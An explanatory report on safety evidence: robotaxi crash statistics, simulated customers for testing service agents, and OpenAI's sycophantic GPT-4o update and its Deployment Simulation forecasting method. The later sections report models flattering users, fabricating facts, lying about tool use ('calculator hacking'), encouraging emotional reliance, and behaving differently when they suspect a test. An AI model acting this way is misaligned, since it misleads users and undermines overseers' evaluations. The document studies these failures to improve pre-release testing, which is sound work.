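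The peer-reviewed studies cover much less driving. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a journal article by Waymo's researchers, covers 56.7 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an earlier study over 7.1 million miles and a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million. Outside the company, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examines crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. It is a preprint, not yet peer-reviewed, and also relies on Waymo for the mileage.

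| Evidence | Status | Miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's researchers, 2024 | Peer-reviewed | 7.1 million | 55% fewer police-reported crashes, 80% fewer injury crashes |
| Waymo's researchers, 2025 | Peer-reviewed | 56.7 million | Largest fall in crashes between vehicles at junctions |
| Insurance claims | Under review, according to Waymo | 25.3 million | 88% fewer property claims, 92% fewer injury claims |
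| Teoh and colleagues, 2026 | Preprint | About 50 million | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes |
| Waymo's website, to June 2026 | Company figures | 271.3 million | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer with serious injury or death |

Waymo has to tell regulators about even tiny bumps, while human drivers often report nothing, so Teoh and colleagues could not compare the two sets of reports directly. They read each account and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They judged that 22 per cent of all companies' incidents were or might be reportable to the police.

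Collision Repair Mag reports 64 Waymo crashes, against 900,509 human ones in about 222 billion miles. The rates are 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. Chance alone could put a count of 64 anywhere between about 49 and 82, so the 95 per cent interval for Waymo's reduction in crash rate relative to human drivers is roughly 60 to 76 per cent.

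This interval does not include the uncertainty from the researchers' judgement. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had a language model apply a similar test. It classed 26.8 per cent of incidents as possibly reportable, compared with the 21.6 per cent Teoh and colleagues had found on a comparable set. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, the reduction would still be 61 per cent, down from 68.

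The company's own figures imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with the 58 or so it would expect from human drivers. With so few crashes, the 95 per cent interval for the reduction runs from about 85 to 99 per cent, assuming the human figure is exact. Police reports that are still missing could raise the count, but even 9 such crashes would mean a reduction of 84 per cent.

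This total combines all of Waymo's software releases, so the average can look excellent even if one release is dangerous. If one release drove ten million miles and had serious crashes at twice the human rate, it would add about four crashes, and the combined figure would still show a reduction of about 87 per cent.

### Which human drivers to compare with

The human benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. That is fair for measuring how robotaxis affect safety on today's roads, but a sober and attentive driver would be harder to beat. Waymo says nobody can calculate a crash rate for such drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. The insurance study also used a stricter benchmark of newer cars with modern safety features, and the reductions hardly changed, at 86 per cent for property claims and 90 per cent for injury claims.

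Location can matter more. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports a crash rate 76 per cent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. Waymo claims 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies count different crashes and calculate the human rate differently. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and dense districts have more crashes. IIHS used the average for the whole urban area, which probably set Waymo a harder standard in San Francisco. In Austin, IIHS found a rate 4 per cent higher than human drivers', but from only about 555,000 miles. Human drivers would have about two crashes over that distance at the average rate for the four cities, so the Austin figure is very weak evidence.

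Waymo also raises its estimate of the injury crash rate for human drivers, because about 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. The correction is reasonable, but it uses a national estimate that may not fit each city.

Many robotaxis drive empty, with nobody inside who could be hurt. In Jang's data, which cover several companies, 28 per cent of driverless cars' more severe crashes involved an injury, compared with 66 per cent for human drivers. For driverless cars with a passenger, the figure was 44 per cent. Empty cars therefore explain about 42 per cent of the gap, although trips with passengers may differ in other ways. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and it counts 82 per cent fewer crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle.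 This suggests that empty seats account for only a small part of the company's lead over human drivers.

### What the record says about deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in their data. By the rule of three, 50 million miles without a death show only that the death rate is below about 6 per 100 million miles. That upper limit is more than five times the national average.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. At the national rate, driving that far would result in about three deaths. Even with no deaths, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on Waymo's death rate would only just match the national average, and a single death would raise it to about 1.75 per 100 million miles. Waymo does not publish deaths separately, saying it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. The national average is a doubtful benchmark, since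 it includes freeways, country roads and motorcycles, whose riders die at about 20 times the overall rate per mile.

The fall in serious injuries is indirect evidence that deaths have fallen too, since many of the same things cause both. This evidence is strong for city streets at moderate speeds but weak for freeways, because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles to include them in its comparison, and a single mistake at 65 mph can kill several people.

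### Fewer injuries and unfamiliar mistakes

In November 2026, Scripps News reported Waymo's 95 per cent figure in the same article as California's ban on the company's driverless cars using freeways. The article also mentioned a CNN analysis from June that had found hundreds of incidents in which robotaxis allegedly ran red lights, drove into oncoming traffic or came within inches of pedestrians. Neither the ban nor these incidents necessarily contradict the 95 per cent figure.

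A crash rate combines crashes with many different causes. Suppose that of every 100 injury crashes by human drivers, 90 come from drink, speed or inattention and 10 from misreading an unusual scene. Over the same distance, a driverless fleet has 5 crashes from the first group of causes and 30 from misreading scenes. Its total of 35 is 65 per cent lower than the human total, although the fleet is much worse at interpreting unusual scenes, which most people do without thinking.

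These numbers are invented, but Waymo's injury crashes do show very uneven gains.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |

In nearly half of Waymo's crashes, its car is hit from behind, largely because the car can do little to stop another driver from running into it. Jang found that in the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle, while human drivers did both equally often. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40 per cent less often per mile than human drivers, which counts against the explanation that they cause these crashes by braking abruptly.

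Many mistakes never enter these tables because nobody gets hurt. A car that passes a stopped school bus without touching anyone adds nothing to the crash rate, though it may have come close to killing a child. If a fleet did this 25 times without hitting anyone, the upper bound on the chance of hitting someone each time would still be about 11 per cent.

Hundreds of lapses may also be a low rate for the distance driven. Waymo equates 220 million miles with about 250 human lifetimes of driving. If Waymo's cars had been involved in 500 of CNN's incidents over that distance, that would be two per lifetime, and many human drivers do worse. But CNN could count only recorded incidents, so the true number is probably higher.

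Because a whole fleet can share one mistake, regulators need to know how often it makes that mistake as well as how often it crashes. To measure this, they could count encounters, such as those with stopped school buses, instead of miles. By the rule of three, 3,000 encounters without a violation would show that a car illegally passes fewer than one in a thousand stopped school buses. A large fleet would probably meet that many long before it had driven 275 million miles, but regulators would have to restart the count whenever new software changed how the cars respond to school buses.

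## Testing customer-service agents with simulated customers

A company usually wants to find a new customer-service agent's mistakes before any customer talks to it. It therefore tests the agent with a user simulator, a second language model that plays the customer. The results apply to real customers only if the simulator causes difficulties about as often as they do.

### Why developers use simulators

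Testing with people is slow and expensive. *SimulatorArena* (2025), which covers maths tutoring and document writing, puts the cost of simulation at under 3 per cent of the cost of human evaluation. Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, calculated that seven simulators cost between 0.6 and 18 cents per customer-service conversation.

A simulator can also restart the same conversation as often as the developer wants, which measures such as pass^k require. A human tester who has exchanged a lamp in one test already knows what the agent will ask in the next. *MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers use simulators to repeat tests after each update and to run stress tests that would not be feasible with people.

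The drawback of simulated customers is that developers no longer sample from the operational profile, the mix of things real customers do. They sample the simulator's behaviour instead, and if it has habits that real customers lack, the agent can look better or worse than it is.

### The same tasks with 451 people and 31 simulators

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured this difference on τ-bench, the test with airline and online-shop tasks. They paid 451 people in the United States to play the customer. Three people attempted each of the 165 tasks, which produced 495 conversations. Each of 31 simulators then did the same tasks with the same agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

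The researchers compared the customers' messages along four dimensions.

| Dimension | Example of what they counted | People | One simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Communication style | Polite messages | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Information pattern | Order numbers and other identifiers per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
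| Clarification | Messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Reaction to errors | Messages that change course | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

For each count, a simulator with value M gets a score against the human value H:

score = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H).

The score is 100 if the values are equal, and the score for a dimension is the average over its counts. GPT-4o scores 48 for politeness and 7 for short messages. Because the formula compares averages, a simulator whose customers are all moderately polite can score as well as one that mixes polite and rude customers in the right proportions.

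A fifth measure, the calibration error, compares how often the agent succeeds with a simulator and with people. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty, using the agent's average success across all simulators. They took the absolute difference between the two success rates at each level and averaged the differences, giving more weight to levels with more tasks. The sixth measure is how closely a simulator's ratings of the conversations match the ratings people gave in a survey.

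The User-Sim Index is the average of the six measures, after converting the calibration error e to 100 × (1 − e). People score 92.7 rather than 100 because one group of people also differs from another.

| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction | Ratings | Calibration error | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (best) | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
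| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 0.172 | 73.5 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 0.140 | 62.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 0.081 | 60.3 |

A developer who wants only an accurate success rate could choose the wrong model by following the index. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has one of the lowest index scores, but its calibration error is as small as the error between groups of people. GPT-5.1 ranks far higher on the index but has twice the calibration error. Zhou and colleagues advise reporting the parts of the index separately.

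### How simulated customers behave

In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. A human participant and GPT-4o each played the customer, and the human needed eight messages while GPT-4o needed three. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the human typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o answered in full sentences, explained that it did not remember the order number and thanked the agent.

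The participant and GPT-4o also reacted differently when an agent was looking at the wrong flight booking. The participant wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o apologised for its own confusion and told the agent to add three bags to the booking anyway. Across all tasks, simulators accused the agent of incompetence less often than people did and suggested another way forward more often. The researchers counted these reactions by searching every message for words and phrases, so the figures do not measure how customers responded to particular errors.

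The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8 per cent with the most favourable one, where its failure rate was about two fifths lower than with people. If an agent were equally likely to succeed at every task, these rates would give it a 16 per cent chance of four successes in a row with people and a 37 per cent chance with that simulator.

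Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" and attribute it partly to simulators volunteering information early. Jain and Sandhu's results cast doubt on that part of the explanation. With GPT-5.5 as the agent, success was on average about 4 percentage points lower when the simulator gave information before the agent asked, though it was higher with some simulators. In successful conversations with early information, the agent looked up or changed about one record fewer, so the simulator had done some of the agent's work without raising the average success rate. The simulators' patience and agreeableness may matter more, but neither group tested them separately.

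The success rate is a rough measure. People judged 70.6 per cent of the conversations that failed τ-bench's database check to be successful. They also judged 33 per cent of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Customers cannot see the database, so they may not notice a mistake in it. Some of τ-bench's answer keys are also wrong. A simulator's ratings do not resolve the disagreement, because GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness more than half the scale higher than people did.

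### Participants in four countries

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's retail tasks, at first changing only the model simulating the customer. Over all 115 tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0 per cent of the time with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer and 75.9 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of this gap could arise because the newer model had seen the published tasks in training.

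They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, who each did four tasks from a set of 18. To choose the set, the researchers had GPT-4o play both customer and agent five times on each candidate task. They picked three tasks at each success rate from 0 to 100 per cent, in steps of 20, so the average success rate in simulation was 50 per cent. With American participants it was 45.2 per cent.

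That gap of 4.8 points is small because much larger gaps in opposite directions partly cancel out. The agent succeeded with 30.8 per cent of the Americans on tasks where it never succeeded in simulation, but with only 39.0 per cent on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60 per cent. The calibration error, which doesn't let such differences cancel, was 15.1 points.

Some of the surprise on the hardest tasks may come from how the researchers chose them. An agent that succeeds at a task 20 per cent of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing all five runs, so the "0 per cent" group probably included tasks that were difficult but not impossible. Chance is a weaker explanation for the gap at 60 per cent, since most retail tasks were easier than that and good luck was no more likely than bad luck.

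The simulator's fit also depended on who the participants were. The table covers those aged 18 to 34, the only age group recruited in every country.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 |

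The differences between countries could easily be due to chance, but the difference between the American dialects is harder to attribute to chance. Across all ages, the agent succeeded with 50.6 per cent of Standard American English speakers and 39.4 per cent of African American Vernacular English speakers, and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. Among people over 55 the gap was 19 percentage points, though only 22 of them spoke African American Vernacular English. All the Standard American English speakers were White and all the others were Black, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of dialect from that of other differences between the groups. A company that tested its agent only with customers simulated by GPT-4o would not have found the gap.

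### Whether simulation makes the test too easy

Zhou's and Seshadri's groups agree that simulated customers are too polite and that agents usually do better with them, on average, than with real customers. Zhou's group also found simulators too wordy, but in the retail conversations Seshadri's group studied, simulated and human customers wrote messages of about the same length. The larger difference is on hard tasks, where Seshadri's group found that simulation made the agent look worse than it was. An average such as 77.8 per cent is not enough to tell whether this also happened in Zhou's experiment. Seshadri's group used an older agent and far fewer tasks, and judged difficulty from a single simulator's results.

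Some simulators make the test harder. On a successor to τ-bench, *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) reports a success rate of 61 per cent with people, but between 7 and 40 per cent with simulators built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. In the worst case, the simulator caused 94 per cent of the failures. A simulator can inflate the score by being too helpful and lower it by giving confused replies. If the two errors cancel out, the success rate will match the rate with people even though the simulator does not behave like them.

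Developers also need to know why an agent fails. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49 per cent of the simulated failures but only 24 per cent of those with people. They blamed the customer in 62 per cent of the failures with people, for example for misunderstanding something. *CUEing User Simulators* blames human customers for only 21 per cent of failures, so the figure depends heavily on the tasks and on how researchers assign blame.

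### Better instructions and larger models

Telling the simulator to behave more like a person has had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 per cent, closer to the 11 per cent among people. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 per cent, compared with 6 per cent among people, and the index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6. Seshadri and colleagues limited the simulator's politeness. This improved calibration for Indian, Kenyan and African American Vernacular English speakers but worsened it for the other two groups.

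Using a more capable model to simulate customers does not reliably help either. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 on the index, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.0 and Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2. OpenAI's models did improve, from 62.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. One plausible reason for the lower scores is that developers train these models to be helpful and clear, while real customers are often unhelpful and unclear.

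The 31 simulators did not include models from the second half of 2026, but newer models still differ from people. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports that a judge could tell Claude Opus 5's conversations from human ones about 92 per cent of the time. *PersonaForge* (2026), however, reports that annotators could tell its own simulator's conversations from human ones only 51.6 per cent of the time. That study used just 64 transcripts, and the researchers had removed clues such as formatting and conversation length.

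### Models trained to imitate users

Another approach is to train a model on messages that real users wrote. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) introduced UserLM, and found that it behaved more like a human user than assistants told to play one. *ChatBench* (2025) found that a simulator without this training could not reproduce people's mistakes, while one trained on real conversations matched people's results more closely.

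The best evidence comes from *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026), which trained copies of a small assistant with different simulators and asked 283 people to compare them. The assistant trained with a role-playing model as its simulator won 51 per cent of comparisons against the original, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages won 58 per cent. In an automated test, larger role-playing simulators brought no further gain, but larger simulators trained on real messages did.

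These results concern open conversation, where a user can say almost anything. The four specialised models in Zhou's experiment did poorly on τ-bench, where the simulated customer has to follow detailed instructions. UserLM sometimes opened by introducing itself as a customer service agent. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, treats assistants' lower scores with UserLM as a sign that it exposes hidden weaknesses, but Zhou and colleagues attribute the low success rates in their own test to the simulator's failure to follow instructions. Their explanation is more convincing for τ-bench, since they compared UserLM's messages with those of people doing the same tasks. They did not train a simulator on customer-service conversations, though doing so might combine the advantages of both approaches.

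### Checking the simulator and sampling real people

Developers can also check whether the simulator did what the test required. Annotators for *τ²-Bench* (2025) found simulator errors in 40 per cent of retail conversations and 47 per cent of airline ones. In 12 per cent of the retail conversations and 13 per cent of the airline ones, the error made the task impossible for any agent. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) reports such errors in only 4 of 194 conversations, and *BizAgentBench* (2026) eliminated rule violations in 50 tasks by stating more clearly when the simulated customer should act.

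Jain and Sandhu found that the simulator had broken its instructions in 24.4 per cent of successful runs. One simulated phone customer said it had turned off airplane mode when it had not. But such checks measure how closely the simulator follows its script. Real customers often volunteer a phone number before anyone asks, so a simulator that follows its script perfectly may be less realistic.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to see whether the conclusions hold. If an agent succeeds in about 64 of 100 human conversations, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 9 points, which is enough to show that a simulated rate of 78 per cent is too high. Narrowing the margin to 3 points takes about 1,000 conversations. A company that wants to know how its agent serves speakers of a particular dialect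 needs a separate sample of them.

### Paid participants and real customers

The people in both studies were playing customers. One retail task gave participants a card with $1,131 of credit, an order costing over $1,160, and four things to try in turn. Someone following instructions may forget one, whereas a real customer knows what they want. Some of the failures that Seshadri and colleagues blamed on customers may therefore come from the role-play. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to discard conversations in which participants had played their part badly, which may have removed some of the confusion and impatience the researchers wanted to measure.

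Role-play can also make people too persistent, because participants have agreed to pursue a goal. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) studied 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. At several points in a sample of these conversations, Chen gave a simulator the preceding messages and asked it to write the customer's next one. Another model classified the real and simulated replies.

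The simulator matched eventual buyers fairly well, but it was less accurate for people who did not buy. They resisted the sale in 25.1 per cent of real replies, compared with 13.5 per cent of simulated ones. When a real customer wrote "Busy", the simulated customer asked about the price. After a sales pitch, customers considered the offer in 75 per cent of simulated replies and 45 per cent of real ones, so a company that tuned its agent on simulated customers would train it to push too hard.

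Chen's data come from one company, and a language model judged every reply. The comparison may understate the problem, because it uses only moments when the real customer answered, and many people refuse by not replying. When Chen told the simulator that customers could lose interest, the simulated customers' average level of interest became almost right, but those representing eventual buyers became too reluctant. Chen could detect this error only because the company's records showed who had paid.

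## Replaying real conversations before a chatbot is released

A trial with real users can also mislead a developer. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a language model used in ChatGPT, after a small group of users had tried the new version and liked it. The company withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI has since published a method for testing a new model on conversations that people have had with an older one.

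### How the GPT-4o update passed its checks

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the company had noticed a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

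OpenAI thinks the fault came from several changes that had each looked beneficial. During part of its training, a language model writes answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write answers that score well. The update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main score's influence, which had been limiting sycophancy.

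OpenAI's automated tests covered mathematics, programming, personality and general usefulness. The results looked good, but no test measured sycophancy. The company had researchers working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Its safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users rather than, for example, anxious people asking for advice.

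The trial with real users was an A/B test, in which a small group gets the new version and everyone else keeps the old one. OpenAI compared the two groups' thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage. Ratings mostly record how people feel about an answer soon after reading it. Someone who asks whether to quit a job may be pleased to hear that the plan is brave, then regret quitting a month later. The trial was an especially poor check on this update because the training had rewarded the same kind of rating. If users rate flattery highly, training on their ratings produces more flattery, which then scores well in the trial. This is a common-cause failure, because one misleading signal affected both the model and the check on it.

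The only warning came from employees who spend time talking to each new model. Some felt that this one's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not mention sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI chose the favourable measurements over their impressions and released the update. It now calls this the wrong decision and has promised to block releases over bad behaviour even when the measurements look good.

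OpenAI says people were also asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more often than a year earlier, but that it had not made this use a main focus of its safety work. The operational profile had moved towards conversations in which flattery can do serious harm, and OpenAI had not adjusted its tests to match.

### How Deployment Simulation works

Developers can keep tests closer to actual use by taking the questions from users. OpenAI's method for this, published in June 2026, is called Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe six operations, which they grouped into five steps:

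1. Draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the old model, after software has removed identifying details. Keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Write grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, old or new, and freeze them. The grader is another language model.
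5. Count the replies the grader flags, and use their share as a forecast.
6. After the release, apply the same grading instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

Suppose a woman asked the old model about a quarrel with her sister, and it answered that both of them had a point. The replay deletes that answer and gives her message to the new model. If the new model replies that her sister is simply jealous, a grader with suitable instructions can flag that answer.

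If the grader flags K of N replies, the forecast rate is (K + ½)/(N + 1). The added ½ and 1 matter only for rare faults. If the grader flags none of 200,000 replies, the forecast is 0.25 per 100,000. Without the additions it would be zero, which would imply that the fault can never occur.

Because the sample is random, testers don't have to list what people might ask, just as with test drives in real traffic. They still have to recognise faults, though. OpenAI's older tests, called Challenging Prompts, also come from real conversations, but only those in which earlier models misbehaved. They show how a model performs on difficult cases, but not how often such cases arise.

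Replayed conversations are also harder for a model to recognise as tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or real use. It classified at least 98.9 per cent of each group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of replayed ones. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently, and sometimes worse. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reasoned about how they would be graded. These models obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

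### Forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The team tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and the other nine include making up facts and lying about using tools.

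For the three older models, the researchers already had the real results when they tested the method. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March, before its release, then improved the method and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the real results until the next day, so the final forecasts were still blind.

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know which problems will become more common. Across the three changes of model, the real rate of some kind of harmful content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts did so in seven. The older tests cover only harmful content. Across all 20 categories, the simulation predicted the direction correctly for 84 per cent of large changes.

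Three of the older tests' six wrong predictions were about extremism. Every model passed every extremism test, so the tests predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation's lead narrows, with nine of ten predictions correct against the older tests' seven. The simulation's extremism forecasts relied on very few replies. Its rate for GPT-5.4 was 1.3 per 100,000, or two or three replies in 200,000.

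Forecasting the rate is harder than forecasting whether it will rise or fall. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 per 100,000, that means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. The table gives some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
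|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but acts as if it had searched for something. The forecast rate was about one in 59,000 replies, but the actual rate was about one in 2,800, or 21 times as high.

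The error for emotional reliance was smaller, but it is relevant to whether the method would have caught the GPT-4o fault. None of the 20 categories measures sycophancy, and one of the closest is emotional reliance, which covers replies that encourage a harmful dependence on the chatbot. The real rate of these replies was three times the forecast.

### Whether simulation beats assuming no change

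A much cheaper forecast is that each fault will remain as common as it was with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better than this overall. It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.66). The researchers scored each forecast p with the formula

score = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]/N,

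where K is the number of flagged replies among N real ones. A lower score is better. The formula penalises a forecast according to how improbable it made the observed count, and being wrong by a given factor costs more for a common fault than for a rare one.

Three categories account for most of the overall result. The simulation did much worse than the other method on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, but it forecast lying about tools well enough to offset more than half of that deficit. Over the other 17 categories combined, the two methods performed almost equally well. The researchers had first recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, a clerical error that made the simulation look better than it was until they corrected it.

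Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was more accurate than assuming no change in eight of the 11 categories whose real rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison favours the simulation, because it selects the categories in which "no change" was bound to be a poor forecast. The simulation was more accurate in only three of the other nine, and a developer can't know before the release which categories will change. But the simulation can warn developers of a growing problem, which assuming no change can never do. For example, it correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools three times as often as GPT-5.2.

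### Why the worst forecasts were wrong

A forecast can fail because people write different things to the new model, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model will work. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also used GPT-5.4 to replay real conversations with GPT-5.4 itself.

Suppose a replay of old conversations forecasts 10 flagged replies per 100,000, a replay of the new model's own conversations gives 12, and the real rate is 30. The change in conversations then accounts for a factor of 1.2 and the unrealistic conditions for a factor of 2.5, which multiply to the full error, a factor of 3. In other cases the two errors can point in opposite directions and partly cancel.

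For GPT-5.4, unrealistic conditions in the replay caused most of the largest errors. If the replay had reproduced the live service perfectly, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. One cause of the mismatch is that the results of tools such as web search keep changing, but Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that their replay generated replies through different software from the live service. They say they have since fixed this.

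This result suggests that users are fairly predictable in aggregate, at least from one model to the next. Conversations with GPT-5.2 were a good guide to the overall mix of messages GPT-5.4 would receive, even though nobody could have predicted what a particular person would type.

The mix of conversations does vary, however. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, rates varied more within one model's time in service than between one model and the next. Users may not be the only reason, since OpenAI also adjusted the models' instructions during those periods. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period, and now think that using only the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

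### What old conversations leave out

The real conversations with GPT-5.4 date from 12 to 26 March 2026, within about three weeks of its release. They include some reactions to the new model, because users' later messages respond to its earlier replies, but they can't include habits that take months to form. In its first statement on GPT-4o, OpenAI said it had failed to account fully for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

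Each replay also stops after one reply. If the new model flatters someone, the replay cannot show whether the person's next message would be more extreme, or how the model would respond to it. Continuing the conversation would take a user simulator, which may not behave like a real person. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but their forecasts did not meaningfully improve. OpenAI uses simulated users to test long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. It deliberately makes these tests difficult, so their failure rates do not measure how often a model fails in ordinary use.

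Replayed conversations also underrepresent new uses. If a new model can book a holiday and the old one could not, few people will have asked the old one to do it. The GPT-5 models were successive versions of one product, and Williams and colleagues caution that their results do not show how well the method would work after a sudden jump in what a model can do.

The sample also left out many existing uses. It contained no conversations from ChatGPT Enterprise, from other companies' software that connects to OpenAI's models, or from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The researchers also excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and conversations from users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. People may well choose temporary chats for their most private subjects, so the missing conversations probably differ from the rest.

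Rare faults can go undetected even in a large sample. Williams and colleagues searched the 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They assumed they would notice any fault that occurred at least ten times. A fault that affects one in 35,000 replies would occur 20 times on average in this sample, with only a 0.5 per cent chance of occurring fewer than ten times. If there were ten such faults, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 5 per cent.

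A fault below this threshold can still affect many people. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in 2025 had sent just one message a week, a fault at the threshold would have occurred about 14,000 times a week. Estimating the rates of much rarer faults requires extrapolating from more common events or weighting the sample towards risky conversations.

Little evidence supports the assumption that the search finds new faults. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that a search of replayed conversations would have revealed it before that model's release. But they ran this search afterwards, when they already knew about the fault, which was fairly common, and they call the result limited evidence.

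### Replaying the work of coding agents

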